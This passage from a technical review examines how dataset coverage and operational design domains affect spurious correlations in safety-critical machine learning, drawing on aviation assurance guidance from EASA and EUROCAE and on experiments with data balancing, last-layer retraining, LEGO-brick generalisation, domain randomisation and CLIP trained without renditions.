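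The DEEL standard also recommends that developers collect data with equipment as close as possible to that used in operation, and validate the system on data from the actual equipment. Cappi and colleagues recommend this to keep the quality of the data the same, but it also protects against unlisted conditions, because testers see the effects of the real lens, compression and software without having to list them. The recommendation would not have prevented the shortcut based on the borders that the processing software created around aeroplane pictures, but it would at least have required a new assessment if that software later changed.

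A dataset can also become less representative over time. Cappi and colleagues call the preservation of representativeness "data currency" and make the system's user responsible for maintaining it, for example by checking that the sensors are still the same as those that collected the data.

The choice of proportions in the drone data is partly a decision about safety. If most drones approach along the camera's axis, position is a valid clue in operation, and a detector that uses it may have higher average accuracy. Such a detector would also be more likely to miss the occasional drone that comes from the side. Uniform coverage gives up a little average accuracy for better protection against that case, which is normally the better choice for a surveillance system.

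### Aviation rules in preparation

For conventional software, aviation authorities check that developers specified each function and then implemented it correctly. A trained network has no such specification for most of its behaviour. EASA therefore proposed "learning assurance", in which developers provide evidence about the data and the learning process. Aviation Today (2021) quotes the agency's first draft, which would shift the focus to the correctness and "completeness/representativeness" of the data. NASA slides on the same guidelines list bias mitigation under correctness, whereas the York guidance treats the correlation between animal and background as a lack of completeness. A developer who followed only one document's completeness objectives could therefore miss a problem that the other document classifies as incompleteness.

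*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) is a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software. In the process it describes, developers first create datasets from the requirements, then train, evaluate and implement the model. At the end, an independent check confirms that the team used the data correctly and that the data meet the requirements for completeness and representativeness. According to the report, any performance guarantee also requires that inputs in operation fit the distribution identified during development, so the system needs a monitor to detect inputs that do not.

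In the second issue of its concept paper, published in 2024, EASA extended its guidance from systems that assist people to systems that cooperate with them. EASA asks applicants to define the ODD, show that their data represent it and verify the system across all the ODD's dimensions. The proposed third issue (EASA, 2026) adds advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent, and techniques such as reinforcement learning. Comments were due by 12 August 2026.

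These papers prepare for rules but are not rules. In a separate proposal, NPA 2025-07, EASA responded to the European Union's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. When EASA (2026) presented its approach to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September, it still called the third issue of the concept paper "proposed".

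Industry is writing its own standard. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and its American counterpart SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019. Their standard, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems and ground equipment that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind.

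EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. In slides for a meeting with the US aviation authority that August, SAE International and EUROCAE gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* committee page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Use cases and other supporting information are due in June 2027. Until the standard is published, developers have a good deal of advice about coverage but no finished industry standard for demonstrating it.

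### Attempts to measure coverage

EASA also funded a two-year project on whether the completeness and representativeness of a dataset can be measured. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports the results, which do not commit EASA. The project team identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether a dataset is complete and representative, and reviewed over 80 publications and tools.

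The consortium tested the most promising methods in stages. The researchers began with small "toy" datasets to make sure that each tool worked, moved on to larger ones that they knew well, and finally applied the suitable methods to data from three aviation tasks:

- transcribing the instructions of air traffic controllers, with several accents and background noise
- finding damage such as dents and lightning strikes in pictures of aircraft
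- replacing the lookup tables of a collision-avoidance system for drones with a neural network

Most methods gave some useful information about tables and images, but none helped with the numerical representations of speech. This is unfortunate because accent, noise and speaking rate are operating parameters, and a controller is an obvious risk if an accent is missing from its data.

Coverage is easiest to check in the collision-avoidance tables. They have few inputs and their entries are already discrete, so an engineer can list the cells and see which ones the data include. A photograph has millions of pixel values but no entry for conditions such as "dusk" or "wet lens", so someone has to record those separately or estimate them from the picture.

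No method could measure even a few of the influencing factors separately from the rest, partly because most of the tools were designed for other purposes. The consortium concluded that no single method or tool is sufficient and that experts have to interpret the results. This agrees with Ashmore and colleagues, who five years earlier had listed measuring completeness across the operating domain as an open problem. An authority that asks for evidence of completeness will therefore receive, instead of a single number, an expert's argument supported by several partial measurements.

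The consortium recommends that developers use the ODD to decide what data to collect before training, then test the trained model and adjust the data to address any poor performance or bias. Testing makes up for some omissions in the ODD, but only if the tests include the conditions where the model fails.

### Human categories and what a network responds to

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, question the whole approach. Engineers can specify a temperature range for a physical component, build it to work in that range and fit a sensor that detects when it gets too hot. A neural network receives arrays of numbers and has no understanding of fog or rain, so they argue that the domain in which it works reliably may be quite different from the one people describe. Adding detail to the description would then be expensive, cover only a few more conditions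 and possibly create false confidence.

One example is an object detector called YOLO, which labelled street art on a building as a bus. Another is an experimental self-driving car that hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. She was pushing a bicycle, and the car's software had repeatedly changed its classification of her before the crash.

The examples do not quite support the argument, since people can easily describe murals and pedestrians with bicycles, and a longer list could have included them. The earlier cases are better evidence, since nobody would naturally list the texture of radar clutter or the difference between two colour channels.

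Ryan and McDermid would keep the human description for designing the model, but then examine the trained model to see where it works. Safety engineers would compare the description with those findings and look for ways to manage each gap, such as a monitor that detects when the system is in that situation. They would retrain the model only if a gap was dangerous and they had no better remedy, because retraining might change where the model works and require a new safety analysis.

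It is a position paper without experiments, and it describes the feasibility of the idea as uncertain. The hardest part is translating what the model responds to into terms that safety engineers can use. Most of the explanation methods in the tests described earlier were unreliable unless somebody already suspected the shortcut, which suggests that this is a serious obstacle. Randomised collection meets part of the objection more simply, because it weakens the link between the label and anything that varies from one session to the next, whether or not people have a word for it.

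Other researchers keep the ODD but change how engineers produce it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a top-down process meant to make each part of a component's ODD traceable to assumptions about the whole system. This should prevent omissions between one document and the next, but it does not address conditions missing from the initial assumptions.

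Some recent work instead derives the ODD from data, because experts find it hard to write one for a complex system whose behaviour they don't fully understand. Such a description can include boundaries that no expert would have drawn, but it also has the same gaps as the data. If a dataset shows tanks only under cloud and empty forest only in sunshine, and the description records only the range of each parameter, a tank in sunshine appears to lie inside the domain because tanks and sunshine both occur in the data. A description that records combinations would exclude that picture. However, a monitor based on it could flag the picture in use only if it responded to the tank as well as the light, which the original network failed to do.

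## Tests of whether coverage removes the bias

Researchers can test the case for coverage by training the same kind of model on different selections of data. If the argument is right, better coverage should raise accuracy on the combinations of class and condition that an ordinarily trained model gets wrong. It usually does, but most of these experiments balance or vary a condition that the researchers already knew about.

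### Balancing a known condition

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses four benchmarks in which a known condition is correlated with the class. In CelebA, the class is whether a person has blond hair, and the condition is their sex. In Waterbirds, the condition is the pasted background. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and contradictions are more common when the second sentence contains a word such as "no" or "never". In CivilComments, the model identifies toxic comments, and the condition is whether the comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims.

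They balanced the groups (combinations of class and condition) in two ways. Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the data but draws from each group equally often during training. They compared these two methods with ordinary training and with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which keeps shifting weight to the groups with the highest error. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and its second column is derived from the published group sizes.

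| Benchmark | Data left after subsampling | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 3% | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | 5% | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| MultiNLI | 4% | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 19% | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |

Subsampling beat ordinary training on all four benchmarks, although it discarded more than four-fifths of the data. The smallest of the four groups in Waterbirds has 56 images, so the balanced set has only 224. Some of the gains are small compared with the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of 3.7 points for ordinary training on CelebA. After subsampling, the worst group still had an error rate of 11% to 31%. Some of those errors may come from groups that are hard to classify, but worst-group accuracy alone cannot show this.

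An artificial example in the same paper suggests why less data can be better. Each input had a true feature, a spurious feature that was faster to learn, and 1,200 noise features. With ordinary training, the model used the spurious feature for most examples and used the noise features to memorise the exceptions. After subsampling, the spurious feature no longer predicted the label, and the model used the true feature.

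Reweighting also solved this example, but only when the researchers stopped training at the right moment. The theory of skews described earlier helps explain the difference. Drawing rare examples more often corrects only the statistical skew, while subsampling removes examples and so can also reduce the geometric skew. When Idrissi and colleagues weakened the safeguards against memorisation, including early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with reweighting and 1.5 points with subsampling.

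*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for max-margin classifiers, discarding data to equalise the groups reduces worst-group error if the features have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A plausible reason is that a larger group tends to contain more extreme examples, which have too much influence on the decision boundary.

MultiNLI is the exception, with group DRO scoring more than eight points above every other method. Only 7% of its sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so a model has to learn other clues for the rest, and subsampling leaves only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs to learn them from. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that losing this much data cancels the benefit of removing a mild correlation. A team that collected more examples of the rare groups instead of discarding data would avoid this loss.

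Subsampling and reweighting cannot supply a combination that is missing from the data. If every tank is photographed under cloud, the group "tank in sunshine" has no examples, so subsampling to equalize the groups would leave no data, and reweighting would have no examples of that group to weight.

### Retraining only the last layer

Labelling the conditions in a whole dataset is expensive. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko et al., 2022) proposes a method that needs balanced data only for its final step.

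1. Train a network on all the data in the ordinary way, without information about the conditions.
2. Keep everything except the last layer, which turns the network's features into a score for each class.
3. Train a new last layer on a much smaller dataset in which all groups are equally common.

The method relies on the observation that ordinary training produces features of both the object and the background. If so, the features are good enough and only their weights are wrong. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains that the last step is a logistic regression on the existing features, so it takes little computation.

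In the earlier example where the light agreed with the label in 95% of the photographs, refitting the two weights on balanced photographs would reduce the light's weight to zero and leave the shape's weight unchanged. Accuracy in the field would rise from 50% to 90%, although the network would still detect the light.

This works only if the true feature reaches the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before that layer. They therefore retrained a classifier on features selected from all the layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. This method still cannot recover a feature the network never learned, and strong simplicity bias could prevent a network from learning it. Retraining on a small balanced dataset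 may then not be enough, and the team would have to balance the data for the original training.

### Missing combinations

Covering every cell is rarely practical, so it matters how well a model performs on the cells left out. Madan and colleagues (2022) studied this in *When and how do convolutional neural networks generalize to out-of-distribution category–viewpoint combinations?* They trained networks to recognise both an object's category and its viewpoint, using images of only some category and viewpoint pairs, and then tested them on images of the remaining pairs.

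The networks did substantially better on unseen pairs of category and viewpoint when training included more of the possible pairs, even if the total number of images stayed the same. A team with a fixed budget would therefore do better to photograph each kind of vehicle from many angles than to take many pictures of each from a few. Separate networks for category and viewpoint also did better on unseen pairs than one network for both tasks, so network design affected how well they generalized from the same data.

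This result gives some support to the short lists of settings that covering arrays produce. It doesn't show that these lists are sufficient, because the experiment varied two properties at a time and a real operating domain may have ten or more parameters.

### A thought experiment with LEGO bricks

A value can also be missing for every class, as when a team never photographs anything at night. Rouhani and Tsotsos (2025), in *Effects of Biases in Geometric and Physics-Based Imaging Attributes on Classification Performance*, examine this case with a thought experiment about a system that sorts LEGO bricks on a conveyor belt to fill orders such as 500 yellow bricks with fewer than six studs. They chose LEGO because, unlike most visual domains, it can be described completely.

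The lighting is fixed, and the camera looks straight down. The 6,800 different pieces (counting each colour separately), three stable poses and 72 orientations on the belt give 1,468,800 possible images. The sorting error has to stay below 18 in a million, the rate at which the factory reportedly produces faulty bricks.

The argument works backwards from a supposed success:

1. Assume that a network trained on every possible image meets the requirement.
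2. Train the same network again without one value of one property, such as the colour yellow.
3. Suppose that this network meets the requirement too.
4. Work out what it would have to infer from the remaining images.
5. If it could not infer this, reject the supposition and estimate the error.

If the training pictures never showed one face of a cube, the network would lack about 35% of the possible kinds of view. There are 26 kinds, which show one, two or three faces, and the missing face appears in nine of them, once alone, four times with one neighbour and four times with two. Rotating the existing pictures would not supply these views, because it cannot reveal a hidden face. Rotation is enough when the pictures lack only an orientation on the belt.

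Rouhani and Tsotsos estimate an overall error of 16.7% if red, blue or yellow is missing, 12.0% for a pose, 1.9% for a size and 0.6% for a shape. They expect no additional error for an orientation, or for green, black or white. They draw three conclusions:

- How well a network generalises depends on how well the training data represent each dimension of the domain.
- Whether that generalisation is useful depends on how much error the application can tolerate.
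- Some properties, such as colours or poses outside the image plane, may be impossible to recover if the training data do not represent them sufficiently.

The estimates are less reliable than the conclusions drawn from them. The argument about yellow assumes that it is a primary colour that no mixture can produce. That rule applies to paint, but a camera records yellow as a combination of red and green. The estimate for poses counts 132 unusual bricks as misclassified in every pose, rather than only in the missing one. The estimate for shapes contains a multiplication error, and the factors given would produce 3.9%. Correcting these figures would still leave the errors for poses and shapes far above 18 in a million.

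A network that recognised 97% of bricks in an unseen condition would look successful in a research paper, but its error rate would be more than 1,600 times what the sorting task allows. A model's ability to generalise to a condition is therefore not a sufficient reason to leave that condition out of the data.

### The test on rendered bricks

Tsotsos and Luo published an earlier version of the argument, with the same three conclusions, in *Probing the Effect of Selection Bias on Generalization* (2021). For the 2025 paper, Rouhani and Tsotsos tested it on about 4.3 million computer-generated images of 837 bricks, training three networks to identify the brick. Each cell below gives the reported accuracy first on held-out images with the same gap as the training data, then on images with the missing values.

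| Missing from training | VGG16 | YOLOv8 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pose | 90% → 8% | 64% → 4% | 89% → 3% |
| A range of colours | 82% → 33% | 62% → 20% | 58% → 2% |
| Some sizes | 97% → 97% | 92% → 78% | 92% → 55% |
| Some shapes | 80% → 68% | 77% → 63% | 87% → 77% |
| Some viewing angles | 73% → 79% | 70% → 80% | 92% → 97% |

Pose and colour caused the largest losses in accuracy, as predicted. In the colour test, the networks had to identify the brick whatever its colour. Every brick appeared in the same training colours, so colour could not help to predict the label, yet accuracy collapsed on new colours. Leaving a range of values out of the training data can therefore greatly reduce accuracy even when the data contain no shortcut, and balancing the existing images would not prevent this.

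Leaving out some viewing angles did not hurt performance, perhaps because the missing angles lay in the middle of the range and the networks could interpolate. Rouhani and Tsotsos suspected that the variety of brick shapes also helped, since other bricks had edges at the missing angles. When they repeated the test with plain rectangular bricks, YOLOv8 scored 99% on familiar angles and 66% on the missing ones. Whether a model can fill a gap in one parameter therefore depends on what else is in the data.

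The figures for size and shape need more caution because whole classes were missing from the initial training data. The researchers had to train the networks further on the full dataset before measuring how well the networks learned the new classes. The results therefore indicate how reusable the old features were, not how a network would respond to a brick it had never seen.

### Randomised simulation

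Tobin and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated scenes. To deal with the visible difference between simulated and real images, they gave up realism, used random, unrealistic textures, and varied properties such as the lighting and camera position. If the variation is wide enough, a real photograph should seem like one more variation.

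On real images, the network located objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, even with other objects in the way, and was accurate enough to guide a robot's grasp. Tremblay and colleagues (2018) later applied the method to detecting cars in real street scenes. They found that training on randomised images and then on real ones gave better results than training on real images alone. This supports using simulation to supplement field data, which can contain conditions nobody thought to randomise.

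Altering existing photographs is cheaper than simulation, but it can change more than the intended condition. Rouhani and Tsotsos give the example of rotating pictures so that a model recognises objects at any angle. This also rotates the direction of the light. That would help in Whitby's version of the tank story, because the angle of the shadows would no longer reveal the label, but it could be harmful for a robot that uses shadows to judge depth. Rouhani and Tsotsos recommend that every dataset come with a "Bias Breakdown", a table of the biases its developers evaluated, the ones they did not, and the likely effect of each on the system's required performance.

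### Removing one shortcut and strengthening another

Most tests of balancing assume that the data contain a single shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and an object beside the car are correlated with the answer. Methods designed to reduce reliance on one shortcut could increase reliance on the other. The study also found that a watermark common in one ImageNet category, which people had not been listing as a parameter, affected nearly every modern vision model tested.

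An extension of the tank example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in the training data the shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, the light 95% and the colour of the foliage 92%, and that their errors are independent. In the field, the shape still agrees with the label 90% of the time, but the light and the foliage colour agree with it only half the time. The table shows the best rule for the training data after a team balances some of the conditions.

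| Conditions balanced | Best rule for the training data | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Majority of the three clues | 98% | 70% |
| Light only | Foliage | 92% | 50% |
| Light and foliage | Shape | 90% | 90% |

Balancing the light alone makes the model worse in the field, so partial coverage is not always better than none. Before the light was balanced, the light and the shape together could outweigh the foliage. Once the light has no weight, the foliage outweighs the shape. The team would probably not notice, since a test that varied only the light would show that the model no longer depended on it. Only a field test would reveal that the model still relied on the foliage.

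### Coverage in web-scale data

Training on web images seems to provide coverage without anyone having to list the conditions, because the web contains pictures of almost everything. CLIP, for example, recognises objects in sketches and paintings much better than older networks trained on photographs. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether CLIP had learned to generalise or had simply seen many sketches and paintings in training.

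An earlier study had removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that the model still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were "renditions", such as drawings, paintings and graphics with simplified textures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the whole category. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, used most of them to train a classifier that separates photographs from renditions, and kept only the images it classified with high confidence. This produced separate collections of 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions.

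They then trained CLIP models from scratch on photographs alone and compared them with models trained on equally many random web images. Both kinds of model did about equally well on photographs. On most tests with renditions, the models trained on photographs were only about 0.4 times as accurate as the others. This ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so adding photographs did not make up for the missing renditions.

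The random web images also differed from the photographs in other ways, so the researchers also replaced some photographs with renditions, keeping the total at 57 million. The table gives accuracy on the test sets after the researchers removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million renditions, the rest photographs | 39.0% | 40.8% |
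| 16 million renditions, the rest photographs | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Including renditions in the training data more than doubled accuracy on them. This is strong evidence that CLIP's apparent robustness to style comes largely from coverage, although the 17.8% accuracy without them is still far better than chance. The paper predicts that the same will hold for larger datasets and other conditions but tests neither.

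The last row also suggests that having a reasonable number of examples of each kind matters much more than uniform coverage. The researchers estimate that 8% to 14% of random web images are renditions, compared with 23% and 28% in the two mixtures, yet training on the random images gives only slightly lower accuracy on renditions. The comparison is imperfect because many web images combine photographs with drawn elements, which may also have helped.

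The result gives developers of safety-critical systems a reason not to treat a large web-trained model as a substitute for coverage. Such a model may handle snow well because the web has many snowy pictures, but that doesn't mean it will handle conditions people rarely photograph and post, such as ice on the lens of an aircraft's camera.

### The cost in average accuracy

Balancing can lower average accuracy by removing a useful clue. In the example with two clues, a model that follows the light is right for 95% of the collected photographs, and one that follows the shape is right for 90%. If the light is just as reliable in use, balancing lowers average accuracy by five percentage points. But it raises worst-group accuracy from zero to 90%, because the model that follows the light gets every tank in sunshine wrong. Following the light gives higher average accuracy only if the light agrees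 with the label more than 90% of the time in use.

The pneumonia study found this kind of trade-off. When both hospitals had the same rate of disease in the training data, the network scored lower on their own patients but higher on patients in Indiana. A hospital that compared the balanced and unbalanced versions on its own records would have chosen the unbalanced one, which did worse in Indiana.

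Uniform coverage also lowers overall accuracy when a team has a fixed budget and some conditions are much more common than others. Suppose that 99% of flights are in clear weather and 1% in fog, that the team can afford 10,000 images, and that the error rate in each condition is 2/√*n*, where *n* is the number of images from that condition. Splitting the images equally between the two conditions gives an average error rate of about 2.8% across all flights, compared with about 2.2% when the images are split in proportion to flights.

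| Clear images | Fog images | Error in clear weather | Error in fog | Average error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 100 | 2.0% | 20.0% | 2.2% |
| 9,554 | 446 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 2.1% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Uniform coverage raises the average error by about a quarter compared with field proportions, but cuts the error in fog to a seventh. The middle row has the lowest average error, with more than four times as much fog as a representative sample. So even a team that cares only about the average should collect extra examples of rare conditions, though not equal numbers of every condition.

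This calculation assumes that the model learns nothing about one condition from images of the other, so it overstates the disadvantage of covering both conditions. In the CLIP experiment, replacing 13 million of the 57 million photographs with renditions lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. When the researchers added renditions without removing any photographs, accuracy on photographs rose slightly. They recommend a fairly even mixture for the best overall result, but the paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about whether photographs or renditions should be in the majority.

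Idrissi and colleagues report only worst-group accuracy, so it is unclear from their work how much balancing lowers average accuracy on the four benchmarks. Their results do, however, give developers reason to be cautious about relying on average accuracy when choosing between models.

### Methods that need no list of conditions

Several training methods are designed to correct a bias without requiring developers to identify it. Just Train Twice (JTT) first trains a model briefly and collects the training examples it misclassifies, then trains a new model on data in which those examples are repeated many times. This relies on the first model learning the shortcut, so that most of the examples it misclassifies are ones where the shortcut fails. A simpler method is to balance only the classes, whose labels the developers already have.

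These methods avoid condition labels in training, but researchers usually still need them to choose the training settings. They train many versions and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a set of examples kept separate from the training data. Idrissi and colleagues tested choosing by average accuracy instead, which requires no condition labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four benchmarks.

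| Method | Condition labels in training | With condition labels in validation | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Reweighting the classes | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Subsampling the classes | No | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Reweighting the groups | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Subsampling the groups | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

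With no condition labels at all, JTT did worse than ordinary training. Labelling the conditions only in the validation set raised the score of ordinary training from 57.9% to 73.5%, higher than any method that used condition labels in training but not in validation. A team that can label only some of its data should therefore start with the examples it uses to choose between models.

Reweighting the classes was the best method that used no condition labels, but this result probably depends on the benchmarks. In three of the four, one class is much rarer than the other, which is part of the reason some combinations of class and condition are rare. In the earlier collection of indoor cats and outdoor dogs, the classes are already the same size, so reweighting them would change nothing.

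JTT has a similar weakness. If the true feature is easier to learn than the spurious one, the first model will misclassify difficult or wrongly labelled pictures instead of exceptions to a shortcut, and repeating those pictures in training may do harm. EIIL failed on the coloured digits for the same reason when its assumption about the spurious feature was wrong. Lin and colleagues proved that no method can avoid such assumptions without extra information.

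More recent results have made this limit more precise but not removed it. The 2026 analysis by Zhou and colleagues implies that a method does not need a list of conditions if its batches of data differ enough in their spurious features. Recording when and where the data were collected, as Lin and colleagues suggest, is an easier way to get such batches than labelling every condition.

Users can also add a warning about spurious features to the prompt, without condition labels or retraining. In the 2025 SpuriVerse experiment, this warning helped GPT-4o, but the model still got about four in ten of the misleading pictures wrong.
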